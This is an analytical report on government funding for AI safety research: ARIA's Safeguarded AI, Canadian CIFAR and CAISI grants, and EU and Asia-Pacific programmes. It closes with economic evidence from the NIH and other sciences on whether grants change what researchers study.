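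### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple intended each of the programme's technical areas to prove one of the main objections wrong. Critics said that nobody can specify what "safe" means in the real world, that AI that met such a specification would be too expensive or too weak to compete, and that companies would choose ordinary AI anyway.

The doubt about specification is the most serious, because a proof applies only to the mathematical model, not the world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees can at best cover rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the physical world, and only over short periods. Many of the worst dangers, such as an engineered disease, depend on human biology, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail.

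A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the proven limit on risk if the model is right, and m the chance that the world does something the model leaves out. Then all anyone can conclude is

P(harm) ≤ p + m.

If p is one in 10,000 but there is a 1% chance, m, that the model is wrong in some important way, the guarantee only limits the risk of failure to about 1%. Making p a thousand times smaller would barely change that. No proof establishes m, so somebody has to estimate it by judgement. Power grids, one of ARIA's favourite examples, can surprise the people who run them. In April 2025 a cascade of excess voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal, and Europe's grid operators called it the first blackout of its kind. A certificate that covered only familiar kinds of failure could have been valid without ruling out that blackout.

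Dalrymple's plan includes measures to address this. The model can represent unknown quantities as ranges without assigning them probabilities, so that the proof has to hold for the worst value in each range. A monitor can check whether the real system still behaves as the model predicts and hand control to a simple backup if it doesn't. These measures reduce m, but wider ranges require a more cautious controller, which also worried the researchers at NSF's 2025 workshop.

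The approach can probably work for narrow systems whose behaviour engineers already understand well. The objection applies much more strongly to Dalrymple's larger hope, because a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people has no comparable model of its surroundings.

### What ARIA funded and why it changed course

Among its first grants, ARIA funded 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that describes how systems fit together. Together, the projects were to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write models, specifications and certificates. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams won grants to explore uses. On one team, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work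 in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where AI with guarantees would help.

| Part of the original plan | What ARIA funded or planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | Kept |
| Software and user interfaces | A £14.2 million call for three to six teams | Expanded |
| Links to law and society | Six teams | Kept |
| Machine learning | Up to five teams to write proposals, then £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled in autumn 2025 |
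| Applications | Nine teams, with a second phase to follow | Second phase dropped in favour of cybersecurity |

The £18 million grant would have gone to a single nonprofit to develop the AI methods the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped the competition around its October 2025 deadline. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, so he thought developers would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. When he told colleagues he would probably pick no winner, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

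This is an unusually clear case of a funder asking whether its own planned research would happen without its money. Dalrymple's argument is convincing for AI that finds proofs, because developers compete to build models that are good at mathematics and programming. It is less convincing for training controllers that are easy to verify. Few of the developers' customers ask for that, so ARIA may have cancelled some research that nobody else will do.

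ARIA then dropped the second phase of its applications work. The plan had assumed that developers might keep the riskiest AI off the open market, leaving room for a safer way to supply it. Developers instead sold increasingly capable models to the public, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this proved the assumption false.

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to the software tools and concedes that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, a much more modest goal than making powerful AI safe.

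Public bodies rarely abandon a plan this quickly. A committee with dozens of partners would have found it hard to cancel its largest grant within days of the deadline. ARIA's freedom to do so also has drawbacks for researchers. Some teams had spent three and a half months preparing proposals for a grant that ARIA never awarded, and the purpose of the theory groups' work changed halfway through. A programme built on one person's forecast also fails or changes when that forecast does. AISI's 60 grants rest on many different guesses about how AI will develop, so no single surprise is likely to make all of them obsolete.

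### Proofs for software

ARIA now spends the programme's applications money on cybersecurity, funding eight projects with £22 million. The average of £2.75 million is about six times the Alignment Project's, if AISI did award £27 million. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. According to ARIA's call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles and use AI to help write programs and machine-checked proofs that the programs are secure. A separate team then attacks the results.

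The idea has a good precedent. A DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, used software with proofs of correctness to protect vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the software held up against sustained attacks. But such proofs have required an enormous amount of labour. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with roughly 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. If AI can cut that labour by a factor of 100, engineers could verify far more of the software that hospitals and power companies depend on.

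Cybersecurity also suits the method better than power grids do. A program's surroundings are mostly other programs and hardware, which people designed and can describe exactly, so they are less likely to leave out something important, though they still can. For example, a proof that ignores timing offers no protection against Spectre, an attack published in 2018 that extracts secrets from a processor by measuring how long its operations take. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. This is skilled work that closely resembles an auditor's.

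The programme will finish at the end of 2027. By then the attackers' results should show whether AI-written proofs make real software harder to break into. They will be much weaker evidence about whether anyone can give a similar guarantee for a general-purpose AI model.

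## Grants in Canada, the European Union and Asia-Pacific

Canada funds four projects in the UK's Alignment Project but spends most of its safety money through its own institutions. Canada's AI safety institute gave more than half of its first budget to a research charity, which awards small grants within months. The EU writes research questions into a work programme that its member governments must approve, then funds teams from several countries to answer them. Asia-Pacific governments mostly fund safety as part of trustworthy AI, which also covers privacy and bias.

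### Canada's safety institute

The C$50 million that Canada set aside in 2024 became the initial five-year budget of its new AI safety institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute, abbreviated CAISI like its American counterpart, is an office inside the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED).

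ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two streams of research. In one, ISED pays the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, to fund researchers who propose their own projects. In the other, the National Research Council, a federal research organisation, works on projects that the government chooses. The council had started 13 of these, on subjects such as deepfake detection, autonomous agents and benchmarks.

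CIFAR's share is C$27 million from November 2024 to March 2029, according to the public record of its agreement with ISED. That leaves C$23 million for the institute's other work, including joint model tests with other countries' institutes, in which Canada has covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The record lists expected results such as new knowledge and trained researchers but gives no targets, so it would be hard to judge later whether the programme had met its aims.

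CIFAR chose a broad scope. In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, Lowey (2025) reports that CIFAR would focus first on known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival.

### CIFAR's grants

CIFAR announced its first ten Catalyst Grants in June 2025, each worth C$100,000 for one year. Each grant would support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). Canada's standard federal fellowship pays a postdoc C$70,000 a year, so one grant would not cover two full salaries at that rate.

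Gauthier Gidel in Montréal is adapting attacks on image classifiers to automatically find weaknesses in language models. Alán Aspuru-Guzik in Toronto wants to equip robotic chemistry laboratories with AI supervisors, a simulated copy of the laboratory and the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. Sheila McIlraith, also in Toronto, is developing ways to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules that AI agents must follow and people can read.

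All ten teams included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a professor whom CIFAR already supported. Choosing known researchers is quick and fairly safe, but they are also the most likely to find money elsewhere, so more of their work might have happened without the grants.

In November 2025 CIFAR added two larger teams, called Solution Networks, with C$700,000 each over two years. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first, which is building a free tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence. Maura Grossman, one of its directors, wants the tool to detect when its results are uncertain. A judge who knows only that a detector is "90% accurate" could easily be misled. Suppose 20 of 1,000 exhibits are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine exhibits. It will flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine exhibits, so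 nearly three-quarters of the exhibits it flags will be genuine.

The second network studies Nigerian Pidgin, which language models often misclassify as toxic or offensive. Researchers in Canada and Nigeria plan to publish bias and safety benchmarks for the language, along with an audit toolkit. This work will be useful to anyone checking a chatbot for discrimination, but it has little to do with risks specific to the most advanced models.

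CIFAR reserved its next round for projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) bases 35% of a proposal's score on potential societal impact and 15% on the applicants' research record. This weighting helps newcomers, but reviewers can judge a research record more reliably than they can predict societal impact. CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects and chose eight, for a little over C$1 million in total.

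*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists the winners. A team at the University of British Columbia will use economic theory to design certification standards for AI systems that take on particular professional roles, for example in healthcare or finance. Auditors would need such standards. Another team will test whether people become easier to persuade when they talk to the same chatbot repeatedly, since most earlier experiments measured a single conversation. Only two of the eight listed teams include someone identified as a CIFAR chair, so the restriction brought in new people.

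Canada's four grants in the Alignment Project are the closest to research on advanced models. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each provides C$165,000 for one year, possibly extended for a second, along with computing. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta will estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect. If n independent tests produce no failures, a statistician can be 95% confident only that

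failure rate < 3/n (approximately).

Showing that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions less than once in a million conversations would therefore take about three million clean tests. Statisticians in other fields have shortcuts for this problem. One, called splitting, breaks a rare event into more common steps:

P(failure) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(failure given B).

Here A might be the conversation turning to a dangerous subject and B the model starting to comply. If each step has a probability of about one in 100, a tester could restart many conversations from saved points and estimate the three probabilities with 10,000 runs each, for a total of 30,000 runs instead of millions. The estimate would miss any failure that skipped A or B, so the tester still has to know roughly how failures happen.

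By the end of March 2026, nearly a third of the way through the agreement's term, CIFAR had announced 24 projects worth a little over C$4 million, or roughly 15% of its C$27 million. It may have spent a larger share, because these awards don't include its other costs.

It is too early for most results. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) highlights a disinformation detector still in development, work on companion chatbots at the Montréal institute Mila, and tests of 11 leading models by the Vector Institute in Toronto. Vector published its tests in April 2025, two months before CIFAR announced the first Catalyst Grants, so the tests almost certainly did not result from those grants.

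### Canada's much larger bet

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, whose Scientist AI project also has a grant from the Alignment Project. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Canada's share is three times the safety institute's initial five-year budget and more than five times what CIFAR has for all its projects, including a C$100,000 Catalyst Grant to Bengio for related work.

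LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Few academic grants could pay for this. If Scientist AI needs training at a large scale before anyone can tell whether it works, 24 small grants would not be enough to find out. But the governments are relying heavily on one technical idea, as ARIA did with Safeguarded AI, and it is much harder to stop funding an organisation with a famous founder than to end a one-year grant.

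According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero has said that its nonprofit structure insulates it from market and government pressures. This independence will be harder to maintain with two governments as major funders, since both have aims besides safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had already named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation under an agreement meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

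The same tension affects the safety institute. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to expand the institute's evaluations of AI models as part of a new national strategy. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the strategy commits more than C$200 million in total to the institute and three national AI research centres. But the government also plans to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer that the institute has agreed to work with on safety research and testing. A poor test result for Cohere's models could reduce the value of the government's shares. Publishing the test methods and full results would help outsiders judge whether the investment had influenced the testing.

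### How the EU sets its calls

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, started with a budget of €95.5 billion. The European Parliament and the member states set its broad objectives in law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then writes a multi-year strategic plan and a more detailed work programme. A committee of national officials votes on the work programme before the Commission adopts it. In each call, known as a topic, the Commission specifies the results it wants, the scope and the budget.

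The Commission also takes advice on many AI topics from Adra, an association of companies and researchers that is its partner in a programme on AI, data and robotics. Industry therefore helps shape the questions, as it does in AI Forge, but national officials can object to the result.

A team normally needs at least three independent organisations, each from a different country. At least one of those countries must be an EU member, and the others must be EU members or have an association agreement with the programme. Outside experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, impact and implementation. A proposal needs at least 3 on each and 10 in total to be considered for funding. The Commission then funds the highest-scoring proposals first until the topic's budget runs out. It aims to sign grants within eight months of the application deadline.

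The procedure makes it hard for one enthusiastic official to dominate, but it is slow. The Commission's 2025 work programme included the topic "Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks", with a deadline that autumn. Projects chosen on the normal timetable would start in mid-2026, about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. AISI and CIFAR had both opened safety grants well before then.

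### From trustworthy AI to advanced models

Most of the EU's earlier money went to trustworthy AI in general. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network led by the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, began in September 2022 with about €7.5 million for three years. Its 26 founding members chose three large problems to work on: guaranteeing that systems are robust, training models jointly without exposing private data, and keeping people in control of automated decisions.

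ELSA also ran public competitions. In one, researchers trained models to answer questions about invoices held by several organisations, without letting the model reveal which suppliers' invoices it had seen. Another tested whether detectors of malicious Android apps still worked as the apps changed or attackers disguised them. These are good tests of robustness and privacy, but a regulator could not use them to determine whether a frontier model could help somebody build a weapon.

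In April 2024 the European Commission opened a €15 million funding topic on explainable and robust AI. A companion topic offered €50 million to extend the capabilities of large AI models for European industry. The difference in funding suggests that the Commission gave safety a lower priority than capabilities.

The 2025 topic on assessing general-purpose models goes further, since it concerns the risks of the models themselves. Another 2025 topic, on robust and trustworthy generative AI for robots and factories, is closer to the older tradition. A team could succeed by making one industrial robot dependable, without learning much about how the underlying model might behave elsewhere.

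The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, buys its most specific safety work through contracts. In mid-2025 it invited bids worth up to €9.08 million in six parts. Five covered risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over an AI system; harmful manipulation; and wider damage to society. Contractors were to work out how each harm could happen, develop tests and help the office run them. The sixth part was for software to test AI agents. The office needs tests it can use in its own supervision, so a contract suits it better than a grant.

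### Asia-Pacific programmes

Singapore's media and technology regulator and its National Research Foundation set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, with S$50 million for research on technologies such as privacy-preserving data sharing. In 2024 the government made the centre its AI safety institute and expanded its work to include testing advanced models. The S$50 million predates that role, so not all of it can be counted as AI safety funding.

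The Japan Science and Technology Agency funds academic research through a scheme called CREST. In 2020 it opened a CREST programme on trusted AI systems. Teams in the programme can normally receive ¥150–500 million over up to five and a half years.

China's National Natural Science Foundation runs a major research plan on explainable and generalisable AI methods. The plan responds to weaknesses in deep learning, including poor robustness and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. Smaller projects have typically received about 800,000 yuan over three years and larger ones about 3 million yuan over four. The plan also supports methods that would make AI more capable and useful in science, so it is only partly a safety programme.

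India's government set aside ₹204.6 million for "Safe and Trusted AI" when it approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024. That is about 0.2% of the mission's budget, compared with 44% for computing. The government selected eight projects that year. One is an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms from the nonprofit CivicDataLab, and others cover bias, explainability and making a trained model forget specified data.

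Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 provided A$29.9 million for a safety institute. The table excludes this money because it funds a government body rather than a grant programme.

| Programme | Funder | Years | Amount | Topics | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst, first round | CIFAR | 2025–26 | C$1M for 10 projects | Misinformation, language models, agents | Winners were teams at Canadian universities |
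| Catalyst, second round | CIFAR | From 2026 | Over C$1M for 8 projects | Society, governance, persuasion, certification | Faculty at Canadian universities |
| Solution Networks | CIFAR, with a partner for one | 2025–27 | C$1.4M for 2 projects | Evidence in court, dialect bias | Winners were teams led from Canada |
| LawZero | Canada and Germany | From 2026 | Up to C$300M | Scientist AI | Direct funding for one organisation |
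| ELSA | European Commission | From 2022, for 3 years | About €7.5M | Robustness, privacy, human oversight | Teams from several European countries |
| Explainable and Robust AI | European Commission | 2024 call | €15M | Explanation, robustness | Teams from at least three eligible countries |
| AI Office contracts | European Commission | 2025 call | Up to €9.08M | Risks of general-purpose models | Organisations bidding for set tasks |
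| Digital Trust Centre | Singapore | From 2022 | S$50M | Privacy, trust, later model testing | Mainly research institutions in Singapore |
| CREST, trusted AI | Japan | From 2020 | ¥150–500M per team | Reliable AI systems | Researchers at Japanese institutions |
| Explainable and generalisable AI | China | Since the early 2020s | About 0.8M or 3M yuan per project | Theory, explanation, robustness | Researchers at Chinese institutions |
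| Safe and Trusted AI | India | From 2024 | ₹204.6M | Bias, explanation, auditing | Indian universities, companies and nonprofits |

### Foreigners, time, computing and regulation

For academic grants, eligibility with these funders generally depends more on where a researcher works than on citizenship. CIFAR's call for social scientists required lead researchers to hold a post at a Canadian university, but the winning teams include people from Cornell University and the American nonprofit FAR.AI. A foreign professor in Toronto could lead such a project, whereas AI Forge does not let professors on temporary US visas lead its projects. Canada joined the relevant part of Horizon Europe in 2024 and South Korea joined in 2025, so teams in both countries can receive EU money for many topics. American teams can often join Horizon Europe projects but usually have to pay their own costs.

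Grants also differ in length. A CREST team can support a student for most of a doctorate, while a professor with a one-year Catalyst Grant has to start looking for the next grant almost immediately. But CREST opened before ChatGPT, so its long plans carry the same risk of becoming outdated as DARPA's early programmes.

CIFAR's second Catalyst round allows at most 20% of a project's budget for computing, or C$14,000 a year on the maximum grant. If renting one high-end AI chip costs C$3.50 an hour, the yearly allowance buys 4,000 hours, or less than six months of continuous use. This is enough for experiments on small models but far too little to train a large one. European researchers can apply separately for free time on the EU's shared supercomputers, but they may not get it when the project needs it.

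None of this funding gives researchers access to the inside of a closed model. Under the AI Act, however, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An expert working for the AI Office could examine a model that its developer would not show to a grant holder, though the need to protect the developer's secrets may limit what the expert can publish. Canada has no comparable law, because a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Its AI safety institute therefore depends on agreements with developers such as Cohere.

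## Evidence from other sciences on whether grants change what researchers study

Governments that fund AI safety assume that grants change what researchers study. Economists have tested this assumption in other sciences, mostly in American medical research, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards billions of dollars a year and keeps records of rejected applicants. Grants do seem to change what researchers study, but most researchers only switch to topics close to their earlier work, and getting them to switch to more distant topics is expensive.

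### Why a grant's effect is hard to measure

Suppose a ministry spends £10 million on interpretability grants and the winners publish 100 papers on the subject. Perhaps 50 of those would have appeared anyway, because the researchers already worked on interpretability and would have found other money. Another 20 might be old work under a new label, from professors who have studied image classifiers for a decade and now call this interpretability because the ministry does. The remaining 30 are the grants' additionality. Crowding out reduces that figure. If ten of the 30 come from people who dropped equally valuable work on robustness, the net gain is 20, and it is smaller if some of the ministry's money replaced a company's.

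For each researcher, the effect of a grant is

effect = Y₁ − Y₀,

where Y₁ is what she does with the grant and Y₀ is what she would have done without it. Nobody can observe both, so every study needs a substitute for Y₀. Researchers who never applied are a poor one, because winners tend to be more productive to begin with. Comparing a topic before and after the programme is no better if the funder chose it because interest was already rising. Relabelling causes trouble for anyone who measures topics by counting words, since applicants borrow the funder's vocabulary, as the holders of one NSF safety grant did almost word for word.

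Funders face the same uncertainty when they choose projects. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, argues that governments should reward programme managers for backing socially useful projects rather than work that companies would do anyway, but he thinks such a system would be difficult to run. A manager gets credit for grants that succeed, and the projects most likely to succeed are often those that somebody else would have funded.

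### Winners and near misses

The results of applicants who almost won a grant are a good substitute for Y₀. A proposal that ranks just above a funder's cut-off is hardly better than one that ranks just below it, so which of them gets funded is largely luck. If winners near the cut-off go on to publish more than losers near it, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

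Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied it to the NIH in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They had the agency's records of proposals submitted between 1980 and 2000, as *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes. NIH officials sometimes fund a proposal below the line or skip one above it, so Jacob and Lefgren had to adjust for this:

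effect of a grant = (jump in papers at the line) / (jump in the chance of funding at the line).

Suppose crossing the funding cutoff raises an applicant's output by half a paper and her chance of funding from 20% to 70%. The effect of a grant is then 0.5 papers divided by the 0.5 increase in the probability of funding, or one paper.

Jacob and Lefgren found that a standard NIH grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that the effect is small because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Their estimate therefore measures the value of winning this grant compared with having to look for another one, and doesn't measure what would happen if the NIH stopped awarding grants altogether.

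The difference matters because a rejected applicant who wins a foundation's grant instead may take it from a third researcher, whose lost papers the comparison doesn't count. A study of the whole budget can detect this loss. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, which covers academic chemistry from 1990 to 2009, found that more funding substantially increased the number of articles. The total budget may matter a great deal to a field even if a single grant makes little difference to an established applicant.

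Grants may do more for early-career researchers. Jacob and Lefgren found in a companion paper that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship, which costs far less than a standard grant, also added about one publication over five years, an increase of about 20%. But results differ between countries and schemes. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian medical researchers who won a presidential grant with those who were rejected, and found no effect.

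All these studies count papers. A grant could move a researcher to a different subject, which is usually what a funder of AI safety wants, without changing the number of papers they publish.

### The price of a change of direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how much money it takes to move scientists to a new subject. Most NIH applicants propose whatever they like, but the agency also issues "requests for applications", which typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests partly to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists were therefore probably not already rushing into these topics, which removes one of the usual reasons for overestimating a programme's effect.

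Myers used software to compare the text of each request with each scientist's earlier publications. Two documents count as similar if they share many terms that are rare elsewhere. He then estimated who applied, using an equation of this form:

P(apply) = α + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals.

Here σ measures how strongly scientists prefer topics close to their own, and φ measures how strongly they respond to money. Comparing the two shows how much extra money makes up for a less familiar topic. The term for rivals is necessary because a large pot of money attracts competitors. Leaving it out would understate how much scientists respond to money and make moving them to new topics look even more expensive.

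In slides for a 2024 course, Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, gives the resulting elasticity as about 0.1. A 1% increase in expected funding thus buys a change of direction of about 0.1%. A 30% change would take

30% / 0.1 = 300% more money,

or four times as much in total. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, says that moves of this size are common and that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make one, which is more than any of the NIH's ordinary grants provide.

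Even a 30% change is smaller than it sounds. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about 30% less similar, although an outsider would see little difference between the two projects.

In practice the NIH doesn't quadruple its grants, because most applicants already work close to the topic. ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, reports that in an earlier version of the study, scientists agreed to change direction for awards about 65% larger than they might otherwise have received. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a request affected the decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

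The money changed the winners' research. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the request. In 2019 Myers wrote that these changes fade after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he answered "Are re-directions persistent?" with yes. While this remains unresolved, a funder shouldn't assume that one round of grants will create a lasting field.

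Directed funding may still be a good use of money despite its high price. Myers also found that the scientists who apply to targeted calls may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost. His estimates apply to one agency's applicants, nearly all of whom had a publication record and a laboratory to run. They provide little evidence about doctoral students, who have much less to abandon.

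### What happens when the money disappears

Funding cuts can be easier to study than new programmes, because politicians sometimes make them for reasons unrelated to the science. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells because extracting them destroys embryos. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) reports that federal money could support only research on some of the cell lines that already existed, and that the policy lasted until March 2009.

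Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared American stem-cell research with work in other countries in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). Suppose that before the policy each group published 100 papers a year, and that afterwards the foreigners publish 240 and the Americans 150. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the American shortfall is

(240 − 150) / 240 = 37.5%.

The real calculation used citations and further comparisons with other subjects, and its result was similar. American output fell 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the gap opened in 2001–2003. It then narrowed, largely because of scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners.

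Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, but they found no significant effect on the total amount of American research over the whole period. This is partly because other funders stepped in. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research through Proposition 71 (Russo 2005, *Follow the Money*), and *Rationalizing Science* notes that nonprofit funders became more important as governments restricted public money. Some foreign governments also invested more because they saw an opportunity to overtake the United States, so the comparison with other countries would overstate the American shortfall caused by lost funding.

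*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studied many funding cuts, following about 18,000 people paid from research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared people whose narrow field lost at least 40% of its federal funding with those whose field never did. The two groups had followed similar trends before the cuts, which makes it more likely that the cuts caused the later differences.

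After a funding cut, researchers published about 15% less, and the missing papers were disproportionately basic and highly cited. The researchers became much less likely to found a high-technology company, but roughly twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent. The additional patents tended to be lower quality. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, so researchers' total funding fell by only 14%.

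Babina and colleagues think the change of funder explains much of this. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or start a company, while companies use contracts to secure rights to the results. Of the patents that went to companies, over 40% went to the company that had funded the researcher, compared with 1.6% if the matches were random. A funding cut can therefore change what researchers do and who can use their results, even when private money replaces much of the lost funding.

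DARPA cut its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. Babina and colleagues' results suggest that this was a poor reason, because company money tends to fund a different kind of research. But their evidence is weakest for computer science itself, because they took publications from PubMed, which covers medicine and the life sciences and leaves out most computer science conferences.

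### Does public money replace private money?

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues traced NIH money to drug companies' patents in *Public R&D Investment and Private Sector Patenting* (2019). They divided medical research into areas such as the genetics of Alzheimer's disease. The effect of the money is hard to isolate because the NIH gives more to promising areas, where companies would file more patents anyway.

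Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using a quirk of the NIH's rules. Committees give each proposal a score, but the agency funds proposals by their rank within a committee. A proposal that scores 80 might be funded if it ranks third in a committee reviewing weak proposals, but not if it ranks tenth in one reviewing strong proposals. Some research areas therefore receive more money than others by luck, so the team could check whether companies later filed more patents in those areas.

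According to Myers's slides, an additional $10 million from the NIH led to about 2.3 more patents by companies, with no matching fall in their patents elsewhere. Each dollar was worth between $0.40 and $1.70 in later drug revenue, and about half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had meant to fund. This is good evidence against simple crowding out, but it also shows that a funder has little control over where the benefits end up.

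Myers and Lauren Lanahan found something similar in energy research. They studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies, using the fact that some states top up these grants for every local winner. They estimated in 2022 that for each patent by a funded company, other inventors produced about three, many of them in quite different technologies.

Defence spending can also attract private money. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry led companies to spend 5–6% more of their own money on research. ITIF (2019), an American technology think tank, gave a figure of 4.3% for the same study, presumably from an earlier draft. If the government spends $100 million on an industry's research and companies spend $400 million, another $10 million of public money would bring in $20–24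 million from companies at the 5–6% rate.

Governments may spend more on research in industries that are about to grow anyway, so Moretti and colleagues based their estimates on changes in predicted defence research. Military budgets rise and fall mainly because of wars and politics, and some industries, such as aerospace, always receive a large share. The published version, by Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), uses data on industries across the OECD group of mostly rich countries and on French companies. Part of the effect may be specific to defence, where a company that helps develop a new aircraft can expect the government to buy it.

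Direct subsidies to companies don't always work as well. In another study from 2000, Wallsten found that federal grants to small American technology companies replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, found that the space race had only modest economic effects, even though NASA's contractors grew. Public money seems to add to private money when it pays for something companies need but wouldn't do themselves, which is more often true of basic research than of product development.

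### Scarce scientists and higher pay

A government can increase research spending without getting much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists responds only slowly to higher pay. When the government spends more, employers compete for much the same people, and part of the money becomes pay rises. He found this in American wage data, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* adds that mining and civil engineers, who do little defence work, did not get the same rises, which makes it less likely that pay was simply rising in all fields of engineering.

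Let e be the elasticity of supply, meaning the percentage increase in the number of scientists when pay rises by 1%. If total spending on salaries rises by g, then approximately

increase in scientists = g × e / (1 + e),

and higher pay absorbs the rest of g. Suppose companies employ 1,000 specialists at $200,000 each, for a total of $200 million. A government then adds $20 million, or 10%. If pay stayed the same, this would hire 100 more people. But suppose e is 0.25. The number of specialists then rises by only about 2%, and pay rises by about 8%, to $216,000.

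| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay | $200,000 | $216,000 |
| Specialists on company money | 1,000 | about 926 |
| Specialists on public money | 0 | about 93 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 1,019 |

The government is paying for 93 specialists, but the country has gained only 19. The other 74 used to work for companies, which can't afford as many people at the higher wage. Goolsbee concluded that ignoring wage increases may make research policy look 30–50% more effective than it is.

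His argument is strongest in the short run, because higher pay eventually persuades more people to train. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, concluded that governments should subsidize the supply of scientists as well as the demand for them.

### What should carry over to AI

Myers's central finding probably applies to AI in a weaker form. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, and single machines in biology often cost more than $100,000. A computer scientist can move from improving image classifiers to explaining them with the same chips and much of the same software, but still has to learn a new literature and give up a lead in the old one. Myers's results also predict that NSF's call for safety guarantees would appeal most to researchers who already worked on them, and it did. AISI wrote separate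 questions for each discipline, which was a cheaper way to attract outsiders than offering larger grants because newcomers could stay closer to their existing work.

The NIH estimates come from a field where a well-funded university laboratory can do most of the important experiments. A cash grant to an AI laboratory with little computing power may achieve less than those estimates suggest, while a grant that includes computing power and access to models may achieve more.

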